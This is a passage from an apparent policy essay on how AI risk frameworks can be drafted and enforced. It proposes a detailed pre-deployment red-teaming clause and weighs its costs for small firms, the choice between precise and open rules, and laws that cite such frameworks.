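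An author can also use its rights over a framework to set conditions on its use. FIRST lets anyone use CVSS for free, but whoever publishes a score must also publish the values behind it, so outsiders can recalculate the score. An AI framework's author could similarly let companies use the framework's name in advertising only if they publish the scope of the assessment, the version tested and the assessor's name.

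Enforcing this would take lawyers and money. Charging certifiers fees would cover the cost, but a framework author that depends on those fees may hesitate to expel a careless certifier. TRUSTe, whose privacy seals attracted worse websites than average, both wrote its rules and sold its seal. A rule about publication costs less to enforce because competitors and journalists can notice when a company breaks it.

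### Rewriting a clause on red-teaming

Many AI frameworks contain some version of the instruction "conduct red-teaming before deployment". Red-teaming means asking people to attack a system as an opponent would. The company selling the housing program could claim it had followed this instruction after its employee asked for an applicant's email address 200 times. A longer clause could read as follows.

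| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a determined person can make the system disclose personal data or take an action its operator has forbidden, so that the developer can fix the problem before release. |
| Minimum evidence | Two or more people who did not build the system attack the version due for release, using the tools and data it will have in service. They try at least four kinds of attack from a published list and adapt some attempts to the system's earlier answers. The record names the version, the testers' experience, the edition of the list, and the attempts and successes for each kind of attack. |
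| When to repeat | The developer repeats the test when it changes the underlying model, adds a tool or a source of data, or learns of a successful attack, and at least every six months. After any other change, it reruns the recorded attacks. |
| Limits | A test without a successful attack shows only that these testers failed with these methods. Buyers should assume that any kind of attack missing from the record would succeed. The developer may state what the testers tried, when and on which version, but may not call the system safe or certified because of the test. |
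| Review date | The author will confirm, revise or withdraw this clause by 31 December 2027. If it does none of these, readers should treat the clause as out of date. |

The new text rules out the company's original test, which used one employee and one kind of attack. It also stops the company from reusing a March test after it changes the model in June. The published list could be NIST's, once it is final, because NIST has added an index for citing individual attacks. If the record names the edition, the developer can use the newest list and a buyer can still see which one that was, so there is no need to choose between a static and a dynamic reference.

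The six-month limit is a judgement call. At the pace METR reports, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would roughly triple in that time, so a tool found harmless in one test might be harmful by the next.

The limits part states what a passed test doesn't show. Even for direct requests, 200 refusals in a row don't prove that the program never leaks, because a program that leaked an address in 1.5% of such requests would still pass a test of this size about one time in twenty. The test also doesn't cover less direct attacks, so the clause tells buyers to assume that untested kinds succeed. That idea comes from FedRAMP, which requires providers to assume that attackers can automate the use of a flaw unless the providers have evidence otherwise.

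The clause is open to new misreadings. Some developers will test only four kinds of attack and choose the four that their system resists best. The rule on untested attacks gives them less to gain from this, but only if buyers read the record. Sales staff would qualify as testers because they didn't build the system, though the record would have to show their lack of experience. A developer that rents its model from another company may not know when that company changes it. A buyer could also mistake the six-month interval for a guarantee that the system is sound for six months.

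The most serious gap is that the clause has no pass mark. A developer could record that 84% of attempts succeeded, release the program and still comply fully. A maximum leak rate set by the author might not suit every buyer, since a rate that is tolerable for an online shop may be unacceptable for a housing office. It would also encourage developers to choose gentle testers. It seems better for the buyer's contract to set the pass mark and for the author to require an honest record.

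### The burden on small firms

Suppose a full test takes two people five days. A developer that updated its system every month and ran the full test each time would need 120 working days a year, more than half of one person's time. If only two of the twelve updates change the model, its tools or its data, and the other ten need only a half-day rerun of the recorded attacks, the total falls to 25 days. Either workload would be minor for a large company but noticeable for a firm with ten employees.

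The events that trigger a test affect the burden more than the test itself does. Authors can also reduce the burden by publishing changes on the same day each year, except for urgent dangers, and by supplying the test files with the rule. Let's Encrypt similarly reduced the burden on small websites by giving them certificates. A framework that changes only once a year will sometimes be wrong for months, but a small firm that can't follow constant changes will be out of date anyway.

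The rewritten clause is also more than 200 words long. Rewriting all 72 subcategories of NIST's AI framework this way would add about 16,000 words, which few people would read. Authors should probably do this only for clauses where a token effort to comply could seriously hurt someone.

### Precise rules and open ones

Each way of drafting a clause suits some conditions and leads to its own kind of misuse.

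| Drafting method | When it works best | How people misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| State a result and leave the method open | Organizations differ and methods change quickly | They claim compliance after doing very little |
| Set a number or a deadline | Outsiders can measure it and the number ages slowly | They aim for the number, or redefine what counts |
| Forbid a named practice | There is good evidence against the practice | They assume that anything not named is allowed |
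| Give illustrative examples | Readers and inspectors both use judgement | They turn the examples into a checklist |
| Set an assumption that the implementer must disprove | Evidence is often missing | They accept weak evidence as proof |

FedRAMP combines several of these measures in its rules on software flaws, which let each provider judge how serious a flaw is for its own service. If the provider hasn't fully dealt with a flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, it must list the flaw as accepted and explain why. A provider can still document a flaw and never fix it, which was Choi's complaint about NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. But it can't describe the flaw as work in progress indefinitely, and its customers can read the explanation.

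Framework authors could be strict about what a company must record and disclose, and more flexible about how it makes its system safe. The objection that precise rules invite gaming is strongest when a number stands for something hard to measure, such as safety, and weaker for rules about records and dates. A company can gain by testing its system against easy attacks, but it gains little by misstating which version it tested, since a buyer can compare that with the version on sale.

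### Laws that cite the framework

None of these measures binds a legislature or a buyer. Ohio, for example, wrote conformity with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework into its statute despite NIST's warnings. But an author can publish a model sentence for citing the framework, which lawyers drafting a bill in a hurry might well copy. The sentence would name the edition, allow a year to adopt the next one, and treat use of the framework as evidence of care rather than proof of it.

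An author can also warn the people who depend on its work before changing it. According to *Two Months In*, FedRAMP required cloud providers to use NIST's own CVSS version 3 scores for software flaws. After NIST stopped routinely producing those scores in April 2026, providers often couldn't follow the rule. A list of the laws, contracts and programmes that cite a document would help its author notice such problems in time. The author could start with the citations that people report, because nobody can find every private contract.

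The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA's June 2026 order doesn't apply to contractors, but that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with them. When NIST publishes its revised AI framework, it could similarly tell federal buyers which phrases to remove from their contracts. It could send Texas the same notice about the Generative AI Profile, but only the state's legislature can change the statute.
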